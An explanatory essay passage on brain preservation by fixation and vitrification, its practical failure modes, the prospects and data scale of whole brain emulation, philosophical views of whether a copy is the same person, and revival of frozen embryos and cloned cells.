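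Because the tissue is already fixed, the cryoprotectant can diffuse in over hours, slowly enough not to dehydrate and crush the cells. In their 2024 review, McKenzie and colleagues judged this the only technique shown to preserve a mammal's connectome, with an accepted argument that the preservation would last a century.

But nobody can restart a fixed brain, because a living neuron depends on proteins that move. Channels open and close to let ions through, pumps push the ions back, and enzymes turn sugar into fuel. The aldehyde's crosslinks hold these proteins still. To restart the brain, someone would have to undo the crosslinks throughout it without disturbing anything else, and no one knows how.

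The first test therefore cannot be run on a fixed brain. Tracing shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't show individual proteins, which are invisible at this resolution and may also matter. Song says that fixation holds nearly all of these proteins in place, which may well be true, but a traced connectome is not evidence for it.

### Pigs whose hearts had stopped

The prize-winning procedure began while the pig was unconscious but still alive, so the pump could take over directly from the heart. With a human client, the law allows preservation to start only after a doctor has declared death. Song's company, Nectome, spent years adapting the method to work after the heart has stopped.

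Song, Anna LaVergne and Borys Wróbel reported the result in a 2026 preprint, whose abstract appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. They used pigs because their blood vessels and brains resemble those of humans. After the heart stopped, they washed out the blood, then perfused the brain with fixative and later with cryoprotectant. According to the abstract, the brains were traceable if washout began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Future Timeline (2026) reports that microscopy showed intact membranes and mitochondria, clear synapses, and branches that the team could follow in three dimensions.

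When washout began at about 18 minutes, preservation failed. *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), a blog post on the work, attributes this to clotting, or "no-reflow", in which blocked small vessels stop fluid from getting through. The time limit therefore depends on how long the vessels stay open. Synapses are still there after fifteen minutes, and Merkle may be right that they remain identifiable for hours, but if the fixative cannot reach them, they keep decaying until something else stops the process.

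This seems to conflict with the BrainEx experiment, in which Vrselja's team got fluid flowing through the small vessels of pig brains four hours after death. Slaughter drains an animal's blood, leaving less to clot, which may partly explain the difference. If so, the 14-minute limit applies only to this procedure under these conditions, and better ways of preventing or clearing blockages might extend it. Nectome already gives its animals heparin, a drug that prevents clots, before death. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports that most of the American doctors surveyed supported prescribing such drugs to dying patients for this purpose.

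The 12-minute figure that Nectome uses in planning for human clients came from experiments on rats, and the 14-minute figure came from experiments on pigs. Nobody has measured the limit in people. The count starts when the heart stops, but by then the brain of a person who dies slowly may have been short of oxygen for hours.

Nectome sells preservation, so its authors have a financial interest in these results. Korosec reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018) that the company had raised more than $200,000 in deposits before it had a service to sell. MIT's Media Lab dropped it as a subcontractor after press coverage of how it promoted its technology.

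Song has since invited outsiders to check the work. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Song preserve a rat whose heart had been stopped for five minutes. Half of the brain was kept overnight at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C. Critch chose slices with a random number generator, had a laboratory at Berkeley image them, and concluded after consulting neuroscientists that both halves were traceable. Critch then recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome, which the company received. This was a real test because the recommendation depended on the result, but it covered only one rat, and an animal's brain is far easier to perfuse on schedule than a client's.

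### Vitrifying without fixation

Most cryonics clients have not had their brains chemically fixed. Their providers used cryoprotectant alone, or neither. Cryoprotectant alone is appealing because it leaves the proteins free to work again, but until recently nobody had good evidence of what it does to a whole brain's fine structure.

In a 2026 preprint, Fahy and colleagues perfused rabbit brains with M22, a vitrification solution, then vitrified, rewarmed and fixed them. They saw no ice damage, and the overall structure had survived, but the brains had shrunk so much that the anatomy was distorted and hard to make out. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* reproduces the abstract.

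The cause is dehydration, which was also a problem in the mouse experiment. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of the preprint, puts the osmotic concentration of M22 at around 100 times that of blood plasma. Water leaves the tissue, and the brain pulls away from the skull and loses half or more of its weight. Cryonics practitioners currently take this shrinkage as a good sign because it shows that the cryoprotectant reached the brain.

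Shrinkage may also be a sign of harm. In the German team's mice, brains that shrank to about 70 per cent of normal weight could recover, but those that shrank below 45 per cent could not. The team cautions against protocols that maximize dehydration. These results make it harder to argue that a client vitrified this way needs only warming and a cure. They do not show that shrunken human brains have lost their memories, because a brain that cannot restart may still have all its connections.

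Fahy's team tried to find out whether the shrinkage hid intact wiring or broken wiring. It perfused more rabbit brains with M22, then partly washed the solution out before fixing them, so that the tissue could swell again:

| Concentration left in the brain | What the electron microscope showed |
|---|---|
| 5 molar | Tissue still very compressed |
| 3 molar | More normal neurons, and synapses with visible packets of transmitter |
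| 1 molar | Well-preserved synapses, but also neurons that had burst |

The team attributes the burst neurons to water rushing back in while cryoprotectant was still inside the cells. It reports that adding other solutes to the wash prevents this, even when all the M22 is removed, but it has not yet published the paper containing the evidence. The 3-molar images are the best of the set, but in places the reviewer still could not tell whether they showed one branch or two. Tracing fails at such places, and a single error can assign a synapse to the wrong neuron.

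The preprint also includes one human brain. The donor was L. Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing, according to the introduction to *Dr. Gregory Fahy on major evidence for human cryopreservation*, given by someone who helped preserve him in December 2014. Coles, who was 73 and dying of cancer, had agreed to let the team sample his brain tissue. His brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died, then spent three hours, chilled, without circulation before perfusion began. The samples were kept in liquid nitrogen for four years.

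When the team warmed the samples, it found no ice damage. The electron microscope showed synapses and mostly intact cells, but the tissue had shrunk heavily. Partial rehydration restored the usual shapes of the large neurons. But the team examined the rehydrated human samples only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether fine branches are continuous. After so many hours without enough oxygen, some membranes could easily have broken, and compressed tissue would hide the gaps.

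The introduction to Fahy's interview calls these results "excellent". They are encouraging about ice formation, which many critics had expected, but they are not evidence that anyone could trace the connections between neurons in the rabbits or in Coles. Cryonics Archive's *Micrographs of Vitrified Brain* contains 43 images from a rabbit study published in 2004 that also show good structure, no ice damage and the effects of dehydration. The new finding is that some of the shrinkage reverses.

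Fahy is chief scientific officer of 21st Century Medicine, and the preprint declares no competing interest. Alcor sells cryonic storage, and its podcast describes the paper as "an extraordinary collaboration with Alcor". This connection matters because the results bear directly on that service.

### How preservation fails in practice

Shrinkage is what happens when perfusion goes well. In practice, it often goes badly:

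| Failure | Cause | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Starved cells swell and their own enzymes digest them | Holes in the tissue, fluid around the capillaries, blurred membranes |
| Clotting | Blocked vessels keep fluid out of the tissue they supply | Patches that the fixative or cryoprotectant never reached, pale on a stained slide |
| Ice | Tissue holds too little cryoprotectant, or cools or warms too slowly | Dull, opaque tissue, with large cavities under the microscope |
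| Cracking | Glassy tissue comes under stress as its temperature changes | Splits that open visibly on rewarming |

These failures tend to occur together. A team that starts late finds more clots, and the clots keep cryoprotectant out of some regions, which then freeze. One part of a brain can therefore look well preserved while another part a few centimetres away is full of ice.

Cracks, ice and decay probably also differ in how much they destroy. A crack separates tissue along a surface but leaves the structure on each side mostly intact, so someone might one day match the two faces. Ice pushes and tears tissue throughout the region where it grows. Decay may be the hardest to reverse, because once molecules break up and drift away, little remains to show where they were. No one has measured how much of a memory survives any of these, so this ranking is a guess based on how each kind of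 damage occurs.

Human cases show how much delay matters. Song's best preservation of a whole human brain used the body of a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who had chosen assisted dying and donated his body to research. Song began perfusion 90 minutes after the man's death. Some regions of the brain received no fluid. Even in a region that did, the tissue around the capillaries was swollen and the tissue between the cell bodies was indistinct. Hayworth looked at the images and did not think the wiring could be traced. Song had once hoped for a two-hour window, which would have allowed teams to work in ordinary hospices, but gave up on it after seeing results like these.

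*Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case from the Erlangen hospital. A woman in her early fifties, also with ALS, asked for her brain to be preserved. Because German law treats assisted suicide as a non-natural death, the police and a prosecutor had to release the body first. Pathologists removed the brain 20 hours after death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. A sample less than a millimetre wide still contained recognizable synapses, but the tissue around them was full of holes. The hospital planned to store the brain permanently at −150 °C, chosen to avoid cracks.

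Two of the hospital's other patients fared worse because officials or undertakers delayed the removal of their brains by more than 24 hours, and the decay was visible to the naked eye. The authors write that these patients' requests "were only met in form but failed in substance". This admission is more credible because their own hospital runs the archive that stores such brains.

Advocates can reply that a broken branch that can't be traced isn't necessarily lost, because a later technology might work out where it ran from the pieces around it. That is possible, and Merkle's criterion requires only that the information be recoverable in principle. But tracing was supposed to provide a test, so that people would not have to rely on hope. *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) notes that electron microscope images are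 hard to interpret when preservation is imperfect, as it commonly is in brain banks. For a brain in that condition, neither electron microscopy nor any other current method can show whether the memories are recoverable.

The successes in animals therefore provide little evidence about most of the several hundred people already in storage. The animals were healthy, and the teams controlled the moment of death and started within minutes. Many clients died of long illnesses or far from a cryonics team. A human brain also weighs about 1.4 kilograms, roughly 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, and heat takes far longer to leave the middle of a larger object. German's team cooled thin slices at about 130 °C a second but whole mouse brains at only about 2.5 °C a second, and says whole mouse brains are already near the upper size limit for its method.

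Before vitrification, providers used glycerol, which left large amounts of ice. *Decompacting Identity* reports that the brains of animals treated the same way fractured so badly that researchers could not perfuse them with fixative and had to slice them. The essay argues that those results probably still apply to today's clients, because cryoprotection is often poor and a lot of ice still forms. Clients frozen without any cryoprotectant are even worse off because, according to McKenzie's review, ice is likely to do substantial damage throughout the brain.

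Someone judging a particular client's chances should therefore find out how long that client's brain went without oxygen, how warm it was at the time, and whether cryoprotectant or fixative reached all of it. The cases of Coles and the woman in Erlangen show that a custodian can also examine a small sample of the brain. But because perfusion is patchy, one well-preserved sample from the back of the brain would be weak evidence that the hippocampus is also well preserved.

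## Judging brain scans and personal records as survival

Suppose a woman named Ruth dies of cancer, and a team fixes her brain with aldehyde well enough for someone to trace its connections. Nobody knows how to restart a fixed brain, so Ruth's most likely route to revival is whole brain emulation, which starts from a scan. Slicing her brain for the scan destroys it, so if the images leave out something that mattered, nobody can rescan the brain to recover it.

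The scan might hold too little data to rebuild Ruth's mind. Even if it held enough, the mind that wakes up might be a new person with her memories. Neuroscientists may find out how much data a scan needs, but they can't determine by examining brains whether the result would be Ruth.

### What a scan leaves out

An electron microscope shows how neurons connect and how large each synapse is, but little of the synapse's molecular makeup. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a working model of the brain must include how strongly and how quickly each synapse affects the next neuron, and that the image only narrows this down. For some types of neuron, the size of a synapse and the type of cell together predict a substantial part of the synapse's strength. But two synapses that look alike can behave differently, and one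 of them may not transmit at all.

Expansion microscopy can recover some of what is missing. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which spreads the molecules far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish fine structures. Labels on particular proteins survive the process. A single snapshot would still not show which neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond, were acting at the time. That loss is probably tolerable, because surgical patients whose brains stop all electrical activity during deep cooling wake up with their memories. A person therefore does not seem to depend on the brain's exact chemical state at any one moment.

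Researchers often estimate the missing values by adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings from a live brain. Kording and colleagues point out that many different settings can produce the same activity, and that more data alone does not remove the ambiguity. In Ruth's case there are no recordings to match.

Their alternative would need no recordings from her. Researchers would measure how synapses and pieces of neurons behave in living tissue, image the same tissue in molecular detail, and train a model to predict the behaviour from the image. They could then apply the model to a brain that nobody had ever recorded. This is the most promising proposal for someone already in storage, but the training data do not yet exist. Kording's team suggests testing the method on the retina first, because its cell types are well understood and experimenters control exactly what light goes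 in. They write that the whole program fails if the method fails there.

The closest existing dataset comes from a mouse. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the animal viewed images, then scanned the same tissue and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The scan lacks the molecular detail that Kording's team wants.

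Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* gives reason not to rely on wiring alone. The worm has only 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

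A scan of the brain also omits the body. Ruth's emulation would need a substitute for her spinal cord, her hormones and the signals from her gut and heart. People survive paralysis and the loss of organs, so she might still be Ruth with a crude substitute. But hunger, tiredness and a racing heart affect how people think, and nobody knows how much a mind would change without them.

### Maps and models so far

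Researchers have complete wiring maps only for small animals:

| Brain | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps from different animals |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a male and a female, including the nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged and traced by software; human checking still under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain |
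| Human | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about a millionth of the brain |

The largest complete map by number of neurons is the male fly's, published in September 2026. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At the same rate per neuron, mapping one would take about 23 million years of labour, and human neurons are far larger and more tangled than a fly's.

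That rate won't last, because most of the labour goes into correcting software's errors in tracing neurons, and the software is improving quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, Ruth's neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain, who work on this software at Google, call a map of the whole human brain out of reach for now. As of 2025, checkers had fully corrected only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample.

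A map is only the starting point for an emulation. Zanichelli's team defines a simulation as a model that matches what a system does, and an emulation as a model that does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. An emulation should therefore keep behaving like the original in untested situations.

The best-known model of a fly's brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, contains over 127,000 simplified neurons based on those of one female. Shiu's team took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and adjusted only one number, which scales the strength of all the connections together. The model's predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results. That is strong evidence that a circuit's wiring carries a lot of information about what it does. But the model omits most neuromodulation,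 and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them.

This model drives Eon Systems' simulated fly. In March 2026, the company's chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," and claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it (Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Shiu's earlier test, which had no virtual body, gave the same figure. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only selects commands such as "go forward" or "groom", and that controllers trained in advance move the legs. A short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

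Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the software between them until the fly walked, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. A worm has no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of Zanichelli's report, agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

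These projects tested behavior common to flies in general. None checked whether the model retained anything the particular fly had learned, which is the result that would matter to Ruth. A convincing demonstration would train one animal but not its sibling, scan both, and show that only the trained animal's emulation displays the learned behavior.

Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the project is useful or feasible. A model trained to match brain data could predict a great deal and still be a simulation in Zanichelli's sense.

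### The size of the data

The images of the human sample, a piece of tissue half the size of a grain of rice, take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. At that rate, images of a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 zettabytes (1.7 trillion gigabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a scan at a resolution of 10 nanometres.

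Ruth's genome is about a trillionth of the size of the brain scan. It takes up 1.5 gigabytes, with 750 megabytes for the set of DNA from each parent.

Most of the 1.7 zettabytes describes the grey level of individual points in the images, and neighbouring points are usually much alike, so the difference in file size doesn't show that storing only the genome loses a trillion times more information about Ruth than it keeps. Zanichelli's report mentions compression methods that shrink such data up to 128-fold.

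A list of Ruth's synapses would be about a millionth of the size of the images. The human sample contains about 150 million synapses, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*. At that density, a whole brain would have about 180 trillion. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so identifying the two neurons at a synapse takes 74, and six more bits could record the synapse's strength. At ten bytes per synapse, the list would take up 1.8 petabytes, which would fit on five of the Southampton team's largest glass discs.

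The list is still about a million times larger than the genome, so the genome cannot specify each connection in Ruth's brain. Growth, chance and experience determined the remaining details. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. Keeping only Ruth's genome therefore loses nearly all of her individual wiring.

But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much of Ruth's wiring made her who she was. Many connections may differ from person to person by chance, with no effect on memory or character. Even a zettabyte of electron microscope images could also omit something important, such as the receptors that set the strength of her synapses.

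### Would the person be the original?

Suppose the scan is good enough, and the emulation is conscious, remembers Ruth's childhood and asks for her husband. Philosophers hold several well-known positions on whether the emulation is Ruth.

On the biological view, Ruth is a human animal, and she lasts as long as that animal does. Eric Olson defends this view in *The Human Animal* (1997). He argues that if surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another body, you would stay in the old one. A computer program is not an animal, so on this view no emulation could be Ruth. The view is also a problem for clients who store only their brains, because the animal may have died with the rest of the body. Some philosophers prefer a milder version on which Ruth goes wherever enough of her living brain goes.

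The psychological view goes back to John Locke, who held in the 1690s that a person extends as far back as her consciousness can reach. Taken literally, this would mean that a woman named Ruth was never the toddler she has forgotten being. Later philosophers therefore replaced direct memory with overlapping chains of memories. Ruth at 70 remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being 10, so all three are the same person. Intentions, beliefs and character traits also count as links.

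Defenders of the psychological view disagree about what has to cause these links. Some require the continued existence of the brain, so on their view the emulation is not Ruth. Others accept any reliable process, so on theirs it could be Ruth, since its memories exist because hers did.

The pattern view, common among advocates of uploading, goes further. On this view, Ruth is a certain organization of information and exists wherever something runs that organization. Just as a novel survives when its manuscript burns if someone has copied the text, Ruth would survive when her brain is sliced if someone has copied the information in it. This is close to Merkle's premise that a complete description of the brain captures the person.

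In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Alexey Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov, two writers on life extension, distinguish "informational identity", which is how similar two minds are, from "observer identity", which is whether a person's exact copy would be that person. Similarity is measurable, at least in principle. They argue that anyone who denies that an exact copy is the original must believe in some further ingredient, such as a soul or continuity of consciousness, and that nobody can measure this ingredient.

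The argument has two weaknesses. The biological view requires no hidden ingredient, because whether the same animal is still alive is an ordinary physical question. And if no measurement could show whether the copy is Ruth, experiments support the belief that it is her no more than the belief that it isn't. Turchin and Chernyakov concede that the question is open, and they sensibly recommend preserving as many kinds of thing as possible, since nobody yet knows which of them matter.

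Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what we have reason to care about in survival is psychological connection to someone in the future, from whatever cause, and that this connection can hold even if that person is not us. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two bodies, with each half able to support his memories and character. If only one transplant worked, he would survive, as people do after losing half a brain to a stroke. If both worked, he could not be both of the resulting people, since they are two. Yet it would be strange to regard this double success as a death.

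### The problem of two copies

The most famous objection to the psychological and pattern views comes from Bernard Williams, who in the 1950s imagined a man named Charles waking up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes. Williams argued that Charles would not be Guy Fawkes, because the same thing could also happen to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers could not both be Guy Fawkes, since they would then be the same person, and nothing would favour one over the other, so neither would be Guy Fawkes. Whether Charles is Guy Fawkes should not depend on what happens to Robert, so Charles would not be Guy Fawkes even if he were the only one who had changed.

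The objection applies directly to stored scans. A custodian would presumably keep backups of Ruth's data, and anyone able to run the data could run it more than once.

One reply adds the condition that there be no rival. In Robert Nozick's version, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), a later person is Ruth if she continues Ruth more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. If there is a tie, nobody is Ruth. This avoids the contradiction, but it has a serious drawback, because whether someone is Ruth can then depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose an emulation was started ten years ago and has lived as Ruth ever since. If an employee in another building had started a second copy that same morning, the first emulation would not have been Ruth, though nothing about her would be different.

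David Lewis replied that two people were there all along. They shared a single body until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Each emulation can then truthfully claim to have lived Ruth's life. The drawback is that the number of people who lay in Ruth's hospital bed depends on how many copies someone makes after she dies.

Defenders of the pattern view can accept that both copies are Ruth, just as two performances can both be the same symphony. This works for a pattern but less well for someone who can suffer. If one emulation is in pain and the other is on holiday, each has her own point of view, and deleting the one in pain would be a loss to her that the other's holiday does not make up for.

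Parfit could accept Williams's conclusion that neither copy is Ruth but still deny that she has lost anything important. He would add that we can at least imagine a brain dividing too, so the same-brain view faces the same puzzle.

Parfit's own hardest case involves a scanner that does not destroy the original. In a version with brain emulation, Ruth is scanned alive, and her emulation is already running when a doctor tells Ruth that she has three days to live. Parfit held that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in Ruth's place would be terrified, and he thought the terror rested on a mistaken belief about what a self is. But if the emulation does not save Ruth when she dies three days after the scan, it is hard to see how it would save her if the scan itself killed her. This seems the best reason to doubt that a destructive scan is a way to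 survive, though someone persuaded by Parfit's brain-division argument can reason in reverse that if emulation after a destructive scan is as good as survival, it is as good for Ruth too.

### Four possible revivals

The positions differ on which of Ruth's possible outcomes count as survival. The table assumes that each emulation is accurate and conscious, and uses the version of the psychological view that accepts any reliable cause but allows no rivals.

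| What a custodian does | Biological view | Psychological view | Pattern view | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs her original brain | Ruth, if her body was kept and a stopped life can resume | Ruth | Ruth | What matters survives |
| Runs one emulation from a destructive scan | Someone new | Ruth | Ruth | What matters survives |
| Runs two emulations from one scan | Two new people | Two new people | Both are Ruth | What matters survives twice |
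| Builds a person from her letters, video and recordings | Someone new | Someone new | Ruth only if every important detail happens to match | A little of what matters survives |

Repairing the original brain has the strongest claim to count as survival, because people with very different theories can agree that the result is Ruth. But this still depends on how the brain is repaired. If machines rebuild a chemically fixed brain by replacing most of its molecules, someone who holds the biological view might reasonably call the result a replica. If the machines also have to guess at connections that decayed, some of the memories will be invented.

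A custodian who doubts that an emulation would be Ruth therefore has a reason to leave her brain unsliced while repair remains possible. Waiting is risky too, since the storage may fail. But slicing is irreversible, and Ruth's survival would then depend entirely on the quality of the scan and a disputed theory of identity.

Whether an emulation counts as survival also depends on whether a computer can be conscious. Turchin and Chernyakov explicitly assume that the same computations would produce the same experience. If they are wrong, an emulation could pass every test of memory without being conscious, and no one would have survived.

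### Rebuilding someone from records

Most people's brains will not be preserved, but many people will leave a lifetime of messages, photographs and recordings. Turchin and Chernyakov call trying to rebuild people from such traces "indirect mind uploading", or digital immortality. They expect a powerful future AI to do this, and they rank it second to cryonics in its chance of success because it rests on more assumptions. They also list "sideloading", in which a living person helps calibrate a computer model of herself.

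After Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda used his text messages to build a chatbot that replied in his style. Rothblatt's proposed mindclones would extend this idea by using far more material.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation. Such a model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diarist never wrote down, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

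A better language model would invent a more plausible childhood, but it could not recover the real one, because the diary does not contain it. If Ruth wrote a thousand words a day for fifty years, she would leave about 18 million words (roughly 110 megabytes of text). A list of the connections in her brain would be about 16 million times larger. Much of that wiring may be irrelevant to who she was, so the ratio may exaggerate the gap, but she surely remembered a great deal that she never wrote down.

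Many different minds could have produced the same records. A letter thanking an aunt for a visit could come from a woman who enjoyed it or from one who was being polite. If Ruth's records leave open just 100 independent yes-or-no facts of this kind, about 10³⁰ different people fit them equally well. Video and audio would settle some of these questions. So would interviews designed to fill gaps in the records, which are the main attraction of sideloading, but they can only be done while Ruth is alive.

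An advocate can reply that a superintelligent AI might have more to work from than Ruth's own papers, including her genome, her relatives' recollections and a deep knowledge of how people of her time and place turned out. This would rule out many wrong reconstructions of her. But general knowledge of people only indicates what is typical. Where Ruth was unusual and left no trace of it, the AI would make her more ordinary than she was, and her family might not notice.

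Turchin and Chernyakov also consider filling the gaps at random, an idea they credit to a writer named Almond. If the universe contains many parallel worlds, a random choice made differently in each would produce the real Ruth in at least one of them. They suggest that AIs in different worlds might coordinate without contact, so that a person who is wrong for one world would be the right one for another. Nobody can check whether such worlds exist, and even if they do, in almost all of them Ruth's husband would meet someone who knew her letters by heart but was not Ruth.

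Secrets could be used to tell a recovered memory from a good guess. While she is alive, Ruth could write down some things she has never told anyone and leave them sealed with a third party. An emulation built from her brain should be able to match many of them if the scan kept her memories, while a person built from her records could match them only by luck. The test would expose a reconstruction that seemed convincing but lacked her memories. It would not prove that the emulation was Ruth, since a copy would pass it too.

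Records could still help a preserved brain. If decay has damaged the region that held the name of Ruth's sister, a letter could supply it. She would then know the name as an amnesiac knows what her family has told her, and the more of her past a custodian had to restore from records, the closer she would be to a person built from them.

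## What frozen cells and stored genomes could bring back

Frozen embryos, frozen skin cells and genome sequences contain nobody's memories, so they could not bring Ruth back as she was. They might still produce a living human, which would matter a great deal if the species were in danger. They differ widely in how much they provide of what is needed to produce one, and the rest has to come from somewhere else.

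### From the freezer to a birth

An embryo needs the least help. A technician thaws it, washes out the cryoprotectant and places it in a woman's uterus. Because it began as a fertilized egg, it already has a complete genome, the machinery to read it, and mitochondria, the small structures that release energy from food. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from the egg.

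A frozen skin cell has a complete genome too, but it can't grow into an embryo by itself. Skin cells and nerve cells in the same body have the same DNA but differ because chemical marks on the DNA keep different genes switched off. To clone an animal, a technician removes the nucleus from an unfertilized egg, puts in the nucleus of the stored cell and starts growth with an electric shock. Inside the egg, the skin cell's marks have to change to those of an embryo, and this often goes wrong. Lab Manager's *Cow Gene Study Shows Why Most Clones Fail* describes research on cloned cattle that points to faulty gene activity as the likely cause of failure.

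With only a sequence, someone would first have to manufacture the DNA, pack it into chromosomes and put them in an egg. The chemical marks on the DNA would also be a problem. In mammals, some genes carry different marks depending on which parent they came from, and an embryo needs a maternal and a paternal set to develop normally. An ordinary genome file does not record these marks. An archive could record them too, but nobody has shown how to write them back across a whole genome.

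| What is in the store | What it supplies | What must come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo | Genome, chemical marks, mitochondria | Womb, someone to raise the child |
| Body cell | Genome in an intact nucleus | Egg with mitochondria, new chemical marks, womb, someone to raise the child |
| Sequence | The order of the DNA letters | The DNA itself, chromosomes, chemical marks, egg with mitochondria, womb, someone to raise the child |

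### Embryos already work

Linda Archerd had kept three embryos in storage since 1994. According to My Modern Met's *Baby Boy Breaks Records After Being Born From a 30-Year-Old Embryo*, two were still viable, the clinic transferred both to Lindsey Pierce, and one implanted and became Thaddeus. One healthy child from three embryos is a much higher success rate than cloning usually has.

Newsday (2025) gives the embryo's time in storage as 11,148 days, about 30.5 years. The longer figure from Guinness World Records probably includes most of the pregnancy. There is little sign that time in the freezer does much harm. By the rule of thumb that Song and Dever use, thirty years in liquid nitrogen amounts to about four minutes of ordinary chemical decay.

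But the birth also required Lindsey Pierce to carry the pregnancy, a clinic that could thaw embryos stored by an old method, and a law that allowed it. In September 2026 a Greek couple had a daughter from an embryo frozen for 22 years, after racing to use it before a government deadline (Associated Press' *After tragedy, a Greek couple welcomes a daughter born from an embryo* (2026)). Frozen embryos could help a small group of survivors rebuild a population if the group included women able to carry a pregnancy. If no such woman were alive, the embryos would be useless until someone built an artificial womb.

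### Clones from frozen cells

The bucardo was a wild goat of the Pyrenees. In 1999 researchers froze skin cells from the last one, a female, who died in 2000. *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (2009) reports the attempt to clone her. The team removed the nuclei from domestic goat eggs, fused the eggs with her cells, and transferred 208 of the resulting embryos to 57 surrogate mothers, which were Spanish ibex or ibex-goat hybrids. Seven became pregnant. One pregnancy lasted to term, and in 2003 the team delivered a female by caesarean section. She looked normal, but her lungs were defective and she died within minutes.

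*De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* (Turner, Keyte and colleagues, 2025) says that a mismatch between the fetus and a surrogate of another kind may have caused the defect. Turner, Keyte and their colleagues all work for Colossal Biosciences, a Dallas company that is trying to recreate extinct animals. Even a healthy calf would have had no mate of its own kind, because all the stored cells came from one female.

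Some writers on de-extinction call any clone a "proxy" for the lost animal because its chemical marks differ from those of its ancestors. The biologist Ben Novak rejects this in *De-Extinction* and calls the calf a "faithful replica". He argues that captive breeding and changed habitats also alter these marks, so by the same reasoning every species that conservationists have rescued is extinct and a proxy has replaced it. He seems right about the marks. The use of goat eggs is a better reason to doubt that the calf was a faithful replica, since it would have inherited goat mitochondria, though these hold only a few dozen of a mammal's roughly 20,000 genes.

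The black-footed ferret, a North American species, shows that clones made from long-frozen cells can survive and reproduce. In 1988 conservationists froze tissue from a ferret named Willa. Her first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born on 10 December 2020, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Innovative Genetic Research Boosts Black-footed Ferret Conservation Efforts by USFWS and Partners* (2021). Two more clones, Noreen and Antonia, followed. Michigan Public's *Baby black-footed ferrets first to be born to a cloned mom* (2024) reports that Antonia later mated and had three kits. One died soon after birth, and the other two developed normally.

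Antonia's kits are the best evidence that a frozen body cell can contribute to a living population. She had advantages the bucardo lacked, including a living male to mate with and a captive breeding programme with decades of experience.

Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Central Asia, is a similar case. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* reports two clones of a stallion whose cells had been frozen since 1980. Domestic mares supplied the eggs and carried the foals, so the clones have mitochondria from domestic horses. Because both clones are male, they should not pass these on.

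Cloning is older than these cases suggest. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* lists frogs cloned in 1957 that grew into fertile adults, including one that came from the nucleus of one species and the egg of another. But frogs develop in water, without a womb. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human.

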